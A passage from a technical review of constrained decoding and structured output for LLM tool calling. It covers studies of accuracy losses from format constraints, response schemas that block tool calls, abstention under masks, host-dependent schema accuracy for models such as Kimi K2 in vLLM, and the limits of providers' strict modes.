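| Significantly better (of 72 combinations) | 42 | 43 |
| Significantly worse (of 72 combinations) | 2 | 11 |

Both raise accuracy by more than the format lowers it on average, so they must do more than undo the format's effect. Hidden reasoning also helps plain answers, raising Qwen3-32B from 84.4% to 93.7% on maths. In the two-pass version, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions than it did with plain answers. The second call may have corrected some mistakes or made unclear answers easier to grade.

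The writing tasks required LaTeX, which lowered a judge model's scores by 5 to 16 points out of 100. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the text itself had become worse. A second pass recovered part of the loss, but hidden reasoning did not reliably help.

A second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds the delay of another call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra call by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the mask. In their later study of constrained decoding, Nguyen and colleagues used the end-of-text token as the trigger, and the switch added fewer than 15 tokens. With format and answer constraints, Llama 3 8B solved 77.8% of school maths problems this way, compared with 77.1% in two passes and 71.8% when it reasoned inside a JSON field.

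On Last Letter, the same model scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside JSON, although Kurt had reported 77%. Kurt's prompt included a worked example in the right format, while the Format Tax prompt only described the fields. The two setups differed in other ways too, but such a large gap for one model on one task supports the view that prompts caused much of the original dispute.

### Models under 3 billion parameters

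Small models that run on phones and laptops have less spare capacity for formatting. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The tasks were two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true-or-false logic and supplying arguments for a calendar tool. One condition only asked for JSON, and the other enforced a schema that allowed only the answer.

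| Share of outputs (%) | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Correct answer, valid or not | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Correct and valid | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

A program that accepts only valid output would have received almost as many correct answers with the schema as without it. But it would also have received far more wrong answers with no sign of an error, whereas without the schema many outputs failed visibly.

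The effect varied by task and model. On arithmetic, the schema cut the share of correct answers from 32.2% to 5.3%, perhaps because it left no room to write out the steps. But without the schema, only 3.3% of outputs were both correct and valid, so the share of usable answers rose slightly. SmolLM2 gave more correct answers with the schema. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

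In a separate test, Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 calendar requests, each requiring a complete tool call. All calls were valid in both conditions, but the share with the right arguments fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under the schema. Of the 104 wrong calls, 102 had only the duration wrong, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone probably did not cause the drop, because with greedy decoding it normally leaves valid calls unchanged. The schema may have forced different spacing or field order, the model may have sampled tokens at random, or the two setups may have differed in some other way. Ray did not test these explanations separately. A developer who sees a similar drop should compare the two outputs token by token before blaming constrained decoding in general.

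In a smaller test with four models, Ray had each model solve the task first and then put the answer into the required format. With this method, 40.7% of answers were both correct and valid, compared with 26.8% for a schema with only an answer field and 36.5% for one that also had a field for reasoning. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 20 examples per task and model.

### What carries over to API calls

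Lee and colleagues exclude function calling from their conclusions. In their tests, the format only determines how the answer looks, while an API schema also limits which answers the model can give. For `get_forecast`, the mask blocks kelvin as a unit as well as wrong punctuation.

In a later study, Nguyen and colleagues first enforced only the JSON format on Last Letter answers, then also required exactly four letters. For Llama 3 8B with free reasoning beforehand, accuracy was 53.6% with the format alone and 71.0% with the four-letter rule added. The rule improved accuracy for all ten models, by 1 to 17.4 points, with the smallest gain for the largest model. Some of the repairs were simple. For example, one model had found the right letters but wrote "H E N E", which the rule turned into "hene".

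The same difference appears between kinds of tasks. JSON mode doubled Gemini's accuracy on Tam and colleagues' diagnosis test, and they suggest this was because it limited the possible answers. Schall and de Melo compared eleven models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (2025) and found that constraints often reduced the accuracy of instruction-tuned models on open-ended generation but not on classification. Choosing a unit from a list resembles classification, but working out how many shares a user can afford is more like the maths problems, so a call that requires it is more likely to benefit from letting the model reason freely first.

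There is also some direct evidence from tool calls. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) replaced JSON with a plain list in which the model writes YES or NO next to each tool, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. But this changes both the format and how the model considers the tools, since it has to decide on each one.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, had 14 closed models solve 309 Berkeley leaderboard tasks using both JSON calls and short Python programs. Eleven models did at least as well in Python as in JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% both ways. Three older GPT models lost 20 to 27 points in Python, mainly because they wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break. In JSON, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 10 points below the much older GPT-4o, so its gain in Python may partly reflect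 a problem with the JSON setup or the scoring.

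## When the constraint blocks the right action: suppressed tool calls and forced ones

A format request may make a model's answers worse, but the model can still give any answer. An agent also has to decide whether to call a tool, and a constraint can remove that choice. If it rules out tool calls, the model has to answer without the information it needs. If it allows only tool calls, the model has to call one even when none fits the request.

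### Six models that stopped calling tools

Agents often work with two kinds of schema. A tool schema describes the arguments of a call, and a response schema describes the final answer so that another program can read it. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) studied requests that include both, after noticing that an agent in a live system stopped using its tools whenever a response schema was on.

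Their standard test is an inquiry from a US lighting importer about 2,000 reels of LED strip. The prompt tells the model to search the web for the buyer's background, look up industry standards in a knowledge base and then write an analysis. The response schema has four fields, including `buyer_background` and `key_findings`. Seven models received the same prompt in three conditions:

| | Tools only: sessions with a call (%) | Tools and response schema: sessions with a call (%) | Response schema only: valid JSON (%) |
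|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six open-weight models | 100 | 0 | 100 (80 for one model in vLLM) |

The open-weight models have between 20 and 397 billion parameters. All six could call tools and could write the required JSON, but none did both in one request.

The failure was often hard to see in the replies. Qwen3.5-122B gave the buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results", and GPT-OSS-20B left important fields empty. Some replies had `need_search` set to true, but no search followed. A program that checks only the schema would accept all of these.

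### The blocked tag

Li and colleagues traced the cause through the code of SGLang, one of the two serving programs they used:

1. SGLang passes the response schema to XGrammar, which compiles it into a grammar.
2. The schema describes a JSON object, so the reply has to begin with an opening brace.
3. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag whose first character is an angle bracket. The mask blocks this tag.
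4. The model writes the brace instead and has to continue the JSON answer to its end.

Suppose a model would almost certainly begin with a tool call. The table shows what two different masks would do to its first token, with made-up probabilities:

| First token | Model's probability | Mask for the response schema | Mask for the schema or a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-call tag | 0.90 | 0 | 0.96 |
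| `{` | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| ordinary text | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

With the first mask, the feasible mass is only 0.04, and the model still has to start the final answer.

JSON allows angle brackets inside strings, so the paper goes too far in saying that the mask blocks them at every point in the reply. The trace covers only three positions: the start of the reply, the start of a field name and the start of a value. The model could have written the tag inside `buyer_background`, but the tag would then have been part of the answer, not a call. A text search of more than 200 replies from one model found no such tag.

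The mask also explains why fine-tuning didn't help. Li and colleagues trained several versions of a model on 200 to 6,000 examples, one of them with reinforcement learning, and none called a tool while the response schema was on. Training changes the model's scores, but the mask applies after the model computes them. If training raised the tag's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, its probability after masking would still be zero.

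Simpler schemas and firmer instructions made no difference either. There were still no tool calls when the schema had only one to three fields, or when `tool_choice` was set to `required`, which is supposed to guarantee a call.

### Weak points in the evidence

Each model had only five runs per condition, all with the same prompt. Five runs are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that called a tool in 45% of sessions would still have a 5% chance of making no calls in five sessions. Only Qwen3.6-35B was tested more broadly, on more than 200 queries about different companies and markets, and it made no calls on any of them.

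The uniform result is believable because a mask blocks the same token in every run. But the trace covers only Qwen's call format. GPT-OSS uses a different format, but its calls don't begin with a brace either, so they probably fail for the same reason. Llama 3.1 writes its calls as JSON, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling* page. Its opening brace would pass, but a strict response schema would then block the call's field names.

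According to Li and colleagues' software list, SGLang and vLLM both used XGrammar to enforce the schema. This undermines their argument that the serving program can't be the cause because the calls disappeared in both.

They also suggest that models may prioritize a schema over taking action, which they call Constraint Priority Inversion. The experiment can't test this, because the mask blocks the call whether or not the model would have made it. The `need_search` field doesn't support the idea either, since a model that would otherwise have searched but can only write JSON might well use a JSON field to indicate that a search is needed. A better test would record the tag's probability before masking, or put the schema in the prompt and leave the mask off.

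GPT-5.4-mini's perfect record is weak evidence about the model itself because, as the paper acknowledges, OpenAI may enforce response schemas in a way that still allows tool calls. Anthropic's documentation likewise says developers can combine strict tool use and JSON answers in one request.

Users of other software have run into the same conflict. AlexysGromard reported that a tool for adding numbers in Ollama, a program for running models locally, worked until the request included a response schema (*Tools not working when providing a schema via format=*). The developer he-yufeng gives the same explanation as Li and colleagues in *fix*, a change proposed for vLLM in April 2026. According to he-yufeng, vLLM had already solved the problem for `required` but not for `auto`, the default setting, which lets the model decide whether to call a tool. The failure with `required` in the paper therefore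 probably came from SGLang.

### Two passes, or one grammar with both options

Li and colleagues restored the calls by splitting the work into two passes:

1. The model receives the tools but no response schema. It makes its calls, and the program collects the results.
2. The model receives the original request and the tool results, but no tools. It writes the final answer under the response schema.

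In the paper's live system, the share of sessions with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%, and all answers were still valid JSON. The paper reports this as a 100% success rate, but it counts any session with a tool call and valid JSON as a success, whether or not the analysis is right.

The second pass takes extra time and has to process the tool results again. The paper counts two rounds of model output per session, up from one. That is probably too low, because sessions had five to eight tool calls and a model normally needs another round to read the results, even if it makes all its calls at once. The model also can't go back for a missing fact once the second pass begins.

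The change he-yufeng proposed is simpler: vLLM drops the response schema if a request has tools and lets the model choose whether to call them. The model can then call tools, but nothing guarantees that its final answer is valid JSON. The first version would also have dropped the schema when the developer had switched tool calls off, but he-yufeng fixed this after an automated reviewer noticed it.

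A structural tag, which switches on a constraint when the model begins a marked section, avoids the conflict without a second pass. The grammar can also enforce a response schema by accepting either a tool call or the JSON answer. The tool-call tag then keeps nearly all its probability as the first token (last column of the probability table), so the model calls the tool. When the result comes back, the model starts a new reply and can choose the opening brace of the JSON answer.

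The two constraints have to be parts of one grammar. Another vLLM change, recorded alongside he-yufeng's, describes requests in which the program set a structural tag and a response schema as separate constraints. vLLM rejected these requests with an error because it accepts only one constraint per request. The developer at least learns of the problem from the error, whereas the masked models returned valid JSON with no warning.

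NVIDIA's Dynamo has an option that lets the model choose between a tool call and a final answer under a schema. It is off by default, so developers who need both have to know to turn it on.

### Settings that force or forbid a call

A developer can also force a call on purpose. According to XGrammar, the grammar for `required` rejects a reply that contains only text. Suppose `get_forecast` is the only tool and a user asks about tenancy law. The model must still call the tool, so it has to invent a city, much as the shop's assistant had to invent an order number. According to vLLM's documentation, forcing a particular function guarantees a "validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

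Even when the first call is right, leaving the setting on after the forecast comes back forces the model to make another call instead of passing the forecast on. The program should switch to `auto` once it has the result.

Forbidding calls can also make the model's answers worse. Dynamo can block the tokens that begin a tool call while leaving the tool descriptions in the prompt. This keeps the beginning of the prompt the same from one turn to the next, so the server can reuse earlier computations. But the prompt still describes tools that the model can't call, and NVIDIA warns that the answers may contain awkward phrasing and fragments of tool calls. By default, Dynamo removes the descriptions when the developer forbids calls, while vLLM keeps them.

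### When "None" is on the list

A constraint doesn't have to force a call, because the list of permitted outputs can include "None". Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether small models with that option still decline when they should. The models only had to name a tool, not supply its arguments.

The test uses 200 pairs of tasks from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, such as one for a Sudoku puzzle or a car park near a hotel, and each lists ten tools. Only one of the lists includes a suitable tool. In the other task the right answer is "None", which the prompt tells the model to give when no tool fits.

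Lee ran three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on English requests and on Korean translations. The tool names, descriptions and instructions stayed in English. Each model answered in three conditions with identical prompts:

- Free: the model can write up to 256 tokens.
- Short: the model has no mask, but generation stops at the end of the first line.
- Constrained: generation also stops after one line, and the mask allows only the ten tool names and "None".

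The short condition is needed because a grammar does two things. It limits which tokens the model can choose, and it determines where the answer ends. If *A* is the share of correct answers, the total effect is

$$
A_{\text{constrained}} - A_{\text{free}} =
\underbrace{(A_{\text{short}} - A_{\text{free}})}_{\text{early stop}} +
\underbrace{(A_{\text{constrained}} - A_{\text{short}})}_{\text{mask}}.
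$$

Comparing only the free and constrained conditions would attribute both effects to the mask. Lee points out that the Format Tax experiments made this kind of comparison, so the average loss of 1.6 points attributed to the mask also includes any effect of stopping early.

The first three columns of numbers give the change in correct abstentions, and the last gives the change in correct tool choices when a suitable tool was available. All are in percentage points.

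| Model and language | Early stop | Mask | Total | Tool choice, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The largest loss was 29.5 points, for the smallest model in English. It correctly declined 65.0% of the time when it wrote freely and 35.5% under the constraint, although "None" was always on the list. In Korean, the same model had a net loss of only 0.5 points, because stopping early lowered its score by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5.

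Tool choice improved in every case, by about 60 points for the largest model. When that model wrote freely, it often named several tools, which Lee's scoring counts as wrong. Stopping it after one line accounts for about 50 of the 60 points, and the mask added only 6 points in English and 13.5 in Korean.

### Repaired answers and broken ones

Lee examined the 698 abstentions, across all runs, that were wrong in the short condition and right under the mask. In 545 of them, the short reply had no readable answer, neither a tool name nor "None". In the other 153, it gave a readable but wrong answer. In no case had the scoring rejected a correct decision because of its wording.

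So most of the repairs replaced a missing answer with a readable one. This fits the Korean result for the smallest model, where 325 of 330 repairs started from an unreadable reply. The model may still have been about to decline when generation stopped, in which case the mask made it produce that answer sooner. The repairs don't show that the model's judgment about whether a tool fits changed.

The 698 repairs include five runs of each task, so they correspond to roughly 140 different cases. But the accuracy figures imply that the mask also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into tool names across the same five runs.

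A mask can force a tool call even when "None" is on the list. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to a sentence such as "The answer is None", 30% to a tool's name and 20% to "None" alone. Without a mask, greedy decoding starts the sentence, and the model declines to call a tool. The mask removes the sentence and rescales the other probabilities to 60% for the tool's name and 40% for "None". The model then outputs the tool's name, even though it had put 70% of its probability on declining.

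Lee's measurements partly support this explanation. For the two larger models, a correct abstention was more likely to break when the mask removed more probability from the first token. There was no clear connection for the smallest model. Lee had also predicted that the mask would break more correct abstentions in Korean than in English. It didn't, and for two of the three models it broke more in English.

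*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* had already reported the same trade-off in English. Limiting the model to a list of names improved its choice of tools but made it less likely to decline when it should.

### How far the abstention result carries

The losses may be different in an ordinary chat service, because Lee gave the models plain text to continue, without the markers that normally separate the user's message from the reply. In English, 48.5% of the smallest model's unconstrained replies in this form had no readable answer, compared with only 1.8% in the normal chat format. In chat format, a mask would therefore have far fewer missing answers to repair, but it would also remove even more of the model's probability at the first token, so it could do more damage. Lee did not run the full comparison in chat format.

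The tests also cover only one family of small models and one serving program. The prompts for tasks without a suitable tool included two worked examples with the answer "None", while the prompts for other tasks had no examples. This probably raised the abstention scores in all three conditions, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

Whether the constraint is worth using depends on how often users ask for something that no tool can do. If a fraction *q* of requests has no suitable tool, the overall change in accuracy is

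$$
q\,\Delta_{\text{abstain}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{tool}}.
$$

For the smallest model in English, this is −29.5*q* + 17.0(1 − *q*), so the constraint reduces the number of correct decisions when more than about 37% of requests have no suitable tool. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 30%. The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but the harm from an unnecessary call ranges from little for a weather lookup to possibly a lot for a cancelled order.

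### Leaving room for no call

A grammar for tool calls should also permit output without a call, unless a call is already known to be necessary. That output can be an ordinary text reply, a "None" option in the list of tools, or a JSON answer that says what is missing. If an agent returns JSON, its grammar should also permit tool calls.

But permitting an option doesn't make the model choose it. Developers can check whether the model still declines by testing requests that none of their tools can handle, with and without the constraint. If it declines much less often with the constraint, they can compare the replies to see whether the early stop or the mask caused the difference.

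A possible remedy is to let the model decide freely whether it needs a tool and apply the mask only when it names the tool. In Lee's tests, the two smaller models declined to call a tool most reliably when they wrote freely, while all three chose tools best under the constraint. Combining the two might keep both advantages, but it would need an extra step for each decision, and Lee did not test it.

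## Schema accuracy in deployed services: Kimi K2, vLLM and commercial strict modes

Most developers send requests to a host rather than running the model or the decoder themselves. The host's software turns the conversation and the tool list into a prompt, runs the model and extracts any tool calls from its text. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it can have many hosts, and its tool calls may be reliable at one and unreliable at another.

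### Moonshot's test for hosts

The best-documented example is Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company says that the model's performance varied between hosts and that users had no easy way to check it. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test that sends a host a fixed set of conversations with tool lists and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It has two measures:

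- Trigger similarity shows how often the host's model makes a call in the same conversations as Moonshot's.
- Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls that fit the schema, in other words their schema validity.

EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, includes a version with 2,000 conversations, half of the original set. It calculates trigger similarity as an F1 score,

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},
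$$

where *P* is the share of the host's calls that come where Moonshot's service also made one, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's model made too.

Neither measure covers call accuracy, so a valid call with the wrong city still gets full marks on both.

Moonshot tested a reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The results include:

| Service | Calls made | Calls that fit the schema | Schema accuracy (%) |
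|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100 |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100 |

Fireworks, an independent host, had perfect schema accuracy but made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's main service. Schema accuracy can't show this kind of difference because it doesn't count calls the model should have made but didn't. Some disagreement is normal, since the test samples tokens at random and even two identical services would sometimes differ on when to make a call. Moonshot puts the trigger similarity of its own Turbo service only at 73% or more.

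With Kimi K2.6 in 2026, Moonshot made the tool-call test one of six tests in a larger suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The others cover sampling settings, images, long answers and programming. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores users had reported to hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a host can't easily repeat it after every software update.

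### How vLLM lost a thousand calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one of these gaps to its causes. A contributor to vLLM ran Moonshot's test with Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 on vLLM 0.11, using 4,000 requests:

| | Calls made | Calls that fit the schema | Schema accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 | 88 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76 |

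The post reports a success rate below 20% for the first run, because the model should have made more than 1,200 calls. vLLM returned only 248, of which 30 broke the schema, so most of the shortfall came from missing calls.

In the first run, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering the user. To find out why, the contributor built the prompt outside vLLM with Kimi's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Most of the failures disappeared when the model received this prompt directly, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

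Kimi's template has a setting that adds a marker for the start of the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the settings that it lists as named parameters, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore dropped the setting without a warning, and the prompt ended right after the user's message. The Kimi team fixed this by making the setting a named parameter.

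Some prompts were still malformed. If an earlier turn contained a tool call and no other text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including the brackets. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both forms.

In other cases the model wrote a usable call but vLLM discarded it. Kimi gives each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM read the function's name from the part between the full stop and the colon. When the model wrote only `search:2`, the parser raised an error. The model tended to omit the prefix when the conversation already contained IDs in another system's format. Moonshot's service renames such IDs before passing them to the model. The contributor recommended that other hosts do the same, and also proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

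After the repairs, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. (The post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, slightly different from the table.) Trigger similarity reached 83.6%. The underlying figures imply that about 1,086 of vLLM's 1,325 calls came where the reference also made one, about 239 were extra, and vLLM omitted about 188 that the reference made.

Schema accuracy, however, fell from 88% to 76%. This number alone would mislead a host about whether the repairs had helped, because the model was now making over five times as many calls. Some of them named tools that weren't in the current request. In one example, the model called an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available.

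These calls are real hallucinations, and fixing the prompts didn't remove them. Moonshot's service prevents them with the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit calls to the tools in the request. The company's perfect score therefore reflects both the model and constrained decoding, which vLLM didn't apply to these calls at the time.

A mask might not make the 318 faulty calls useful. A model that has begun a call to the missing image generator would have to pick another tool, and neither of Moonshot's measures would count that as an error.

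NVIDIA had similar trouble with Kimi K2.6 in its Dynamo software. Dynamo 1.2 failed 22 of 36 tool-calling tests. Errors in parsing and handling API messages caused 18 of these failures, and three were timeouts. In some tests the call ended up in the model's reasoning text, where the client program couldn't use it. A later version failed only two tests, both because the model asked a question instead of searching.

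### Ubicloud's move from 92% to 100%

vLLM has since gained the kind of mask that the Kimi test lacked. In a change merged in May 2026, Seven-Streams (2026), in *feat*, used XGrammar's ready-made structural tags to extend strict tool calling to more models. Whether the mask is on still depends on the request. According to vLLM, the software always enforces the schema when the developer requires a call or names a function. When the model may choose whether to call a tool, at least one tool must be marked as strict, and the parser for that model must support structural tags. Otherwise the model writes freely.

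Version 0.31 also lets the host set a minimum strictness level for all requests. CodeReport Global's *vLLM Tool Calls Wrong?* (2026) describes a level called `function`, which constrains the call's format and the function's name. A stricter level, `parameter`, evidently constrains the arguments too.

Ubicloud, a company that hosts open-weight models, reported its results with this version in October 2026. According to Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*, it had been maintaining its own modified copy of vLLM to reach 100% schema accuracy with Kimi and DeepSeek models, and could now get the same result with the standard software. Blanco (2026), in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling*, gives the comparison for Kimi K2.6 on Moonshot's test:

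| Software | Constrained decoding | Schema accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.28 | off | 92 |
| vLLM 0.31 | on | 100 |

Ubicloud tested its own service, and it changed the software version and turned on the mask at the same time. Given the many repairs in the earlier Kimi case, version 0.31 could quite possibly have scored above 92% even without the mask. Red Hat (2026) is another reason for caution, because it credits newer versions of vLLM and of OGX, the software that handles the API requests, with higher accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard, where the old combination scored 44.8%. Running version 0.31 with the mask off would show how much of Ubicloud's gain came from constrained decoding.

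The 100% figure is believable but not very informative, because the test checks the same schema that the mask enforces. Anything less would indicate a fault or a truncated call. The mask can't have raised call accuracy by more than about 8 points, because only 8% of the calls were invalid without it.

vLLM leaves this feature off by default because, according to Blanco, it breaks some models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. A user's bug report on Hugging Face, *tool_choice*, describes failures of this kind with GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24. When the user required a tool call, the grammar rejected tokens that the model had already produced, and the server returned an error. With four more complex tools and no length limit, the request ran until the client stopped waiting.

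The user blames special tokens that GLM-5.2 normally writes but the grammar doesn't allow. A working mask would have blocked those tokens, so it's more likely that the mask wasn't active at that point in the reply, or that the mask and the checker had ended up at different positions.

Hosts can also get poor results from a simple configuration error. Model families mark their tool calls differently, so vLLM needs the right parser for each. Blanco describes a team that moved an agent from a commercial service to its own vLLM server running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy fell to 70% because the server used the wrong parser, and rose above 97% once the team corrected the configuration.

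### Six schema features on 24 models

Moonshot's test measures whether calls fit ordinary tool schemas. Ola Hungerford tested less common schema features in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity* (2026). The reason was a July 2026 update to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, which allows tool developers to use the full JSON Schema language. Each of six demonstration tools used one feature or group of features:

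| Name in JSON Schema | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| enums and related keywords | a closed list of values, some with display titles |
| top-level `oneOf` | exactly one of several sets of arguments, such as an ID or a name |
| `const` union | alternatives that a fixed value tells apart |
| `$ref` | a definition stored elsewhere in the schema |
| `if` / `then` | a rule that depends on another value |
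| `prefixItems` | a list with a set meaning for each position, such as a point's coordinates |

Hungerford ran 20 trials of each tool on each of 24 models. A trial passed if the arguments satisfied the schema and used the feature correctly. With so few trials, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, but in many cases a model failed all 20 trials with a tool.

Some of them were the model's own. Two Qwen models never handled the either/or rule correctly at any host that accepted the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on alternatives with a fixed value, which the larger Claude models handled. Many other failures depended on the host:

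| Model and feature | Passed every trial | Failed every trial | Refused the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, `prefixItems` | Together | – | Moonshot AI |
| MiniMax M3, `prefixItems` | Fireworks, Novita, Together | DeepInfra | – |
| GLM-5.2, `$ref` | DeepInfra, Together | Scaleway, Z.ai | Fireworks |
| GPT-OSS-120B, enums | Fireworks, Together | DeepInfra, Novita, Scaleway | – |

The model's developer is not always the best host. Moonshot's own service rejected a schema that Kimi K3 handled perfectly when hosted by Together, and GLM-5.2 failed every reference test when hosted by its developer, Z.ai. A host's results can also change. With GPT-OSS-120B, DeepInfra scored 65% on references in the main test and 100% in the comparison of hosts.

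Google's service had a less obvious problem. A schema can give each option a value for the program and a title for people, such as `C` with the title "Celsius". When Hungerford asked Gemini models to list the permitted values, all three generations gave only the titles, so the values apparently never reached them. The two Gemini 3.1 models returned titles in their calls, although the schema required values. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed by working out the values from the default and the order of the options. A developer who saw only the calls would probably blame Gemini 3.1 for making up values.

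The study mainly shows how well models follow schemas without constrained decoding. To check whether masks had produced the perfect scores, Hungerford told the model at DeepInfra to break the schema. It did, so the host wasn't enforcing the schema. Hungerford also switched strict mode off where necessary for OpenAI and other providers that offer it.

The tasks were also easy, because each trial had one tool and the standard prompts supplied values that already fitted the schema. Hungerford repeated the test with more natural wording for 22 of the models, and 115 of 128 comparable results did not change. Weaker models depended more on the helpful wording. Gemma 4 31B fell from 65% to 0% on the either/or rule, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 65% to 30% on references.

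Invalid arguments don't always cause an error later. Hungerford found that the standard MCP software for TypeScript and Python doesn't fully check calls against the new schema language unless the tool's developer adds a suitable checker.

### Valid output under load

A test that sends one request at a time can miss failures that appear when a service is busy. Manikandan Kurup measured the effect of load for DigitalOcean, a cloud company, in *Structured Output Reliability at Scale*. The test used four kinds of schema, including a nested tool call, and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 400, according to *DigitalOcean measured structured output under load, and its own managed endpoint slipped* (2026).

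| Service | Valid responses, light load (%) | Valid responses, heavy load (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own server: vLLM with XGrammar, one H100 | 100 | 100 |
| DigitalOcean's managed service | 100 | about 85 |

On Kurup's own server, heavy load made users wait longer but didn't weaken the mask, and all returned responses stayed valid even with 270 requests queued. On the managed service, some responses ended early and left incomplete JSON. DigitalOcean doesn't disclose which engine or settings that service uses, so the test can't show why it cut responses short. The test does show that a developer can't rule out truncation by testing a schema only under light load.

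When a response is cut off by the length limit, retrying with the same limit tends to produce another truncated response and adds to the load. Kurup recommends checking first whether generation finished, then whether the text parses, then whether it matches the schema, and finally whether the values make sense. Each failure needs a different fix. A truncated call may need a higher limit, while a wrong value may need more information from the user.

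The last check matters even with a perfect mask. One response in the test had every required field with the right type but gave an invoice total of 38.58 for items worth 34.65.

Kurup also found that XGrammar ignored three constraints that another engine enforced, all on fields whose type the schema didn't state. An example would be a minimum on a field not declared as a number. The server was in strict mode and gave no warning. Stating every type is an easy precaution, though developers should still test the schema with values it ought to reject.

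### What strict modes leave out

Commercial strict modes guarantee that output follows only the parts of a schema that the provider supports. Full support would be hard to achieve. A case study by the company .txt, published by JSON Schema, gives the example of a list without duplicates, where the checker has to remember every earlier item, however long the list becomes. The company sells an engine that competes on schema support, but the difficulty is real, because a context-free grammar can't compare each new item in a list with all the earlier ones.

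Providers deal with unsupported features in different ways:

| Service | Feature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, strict mode | optional arguments | the developer must mark them as required and allow null |
| OpenAI | closed lists of more than 1,000 values | over the limit |
| OpenAI, older chat endpoint | top-level `oneOf` | the service refuses the schema |
| Anthropic | top-level `oneOf` | the service refuses the schema |
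| Anthropic, strict mode | numerical minimums and maximums | the service returns an error |
| Google | fixed values with display titles | the model receives only the titles |

The loss of information at Google is harder to notice than a refusal because the service accepts the schema and the calls look plausible. Rules can also differ between one company's endpoints. In Hungerford's results, OpenAI's newer Responses endpoint accepted the top-level `oneOf` that its older one refused, at least with strict mode off.

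Rewriting a schema to suit a provider can make it less exact. Suppose a tool looks up a record by ID or by name, but not both:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "id":   {"type": "string"},
    "name": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "oneOf": [
    {"required": ["id"]},
    {"required": ["name"]}
  ],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If the service doesn't accept the `oneOf`, the developer can remove it, mark both fields as required and allow null in each. The two versions then permit different calls:

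| The model supplies | Original schema | Rewritten schema |
|---|---|---|
| only an ID | valid | valid |
| only a name | valid | valid |
| both | invalid | valid |
| neither | invalid | valid |

The mask now enforces the rewritten schema perfectly, but it permits two kinds of call that the tool doesn't accept, and the developer has to catch these in ordinary code. Two separate tools, one for IDs and one for names, would keep the rule exact but make the tool list longer. The developer could also put the alternatives inside a single required field. The larger Claude models handled such alternatives in Hungerford's test, but that test doesn't show whether Anthropic's strict mode would enforce them.

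The same trade-off applies to developers who run their own server. vLLM recommends OpenAI's style for strict schemas, which rules out additional properties. A tool designed to accept arbitrary extra fields, such as user-chosen labels, doesn't fit this style. The developer could replace the extra fields with a list of name-value pairs and convert the list back before running the tool.

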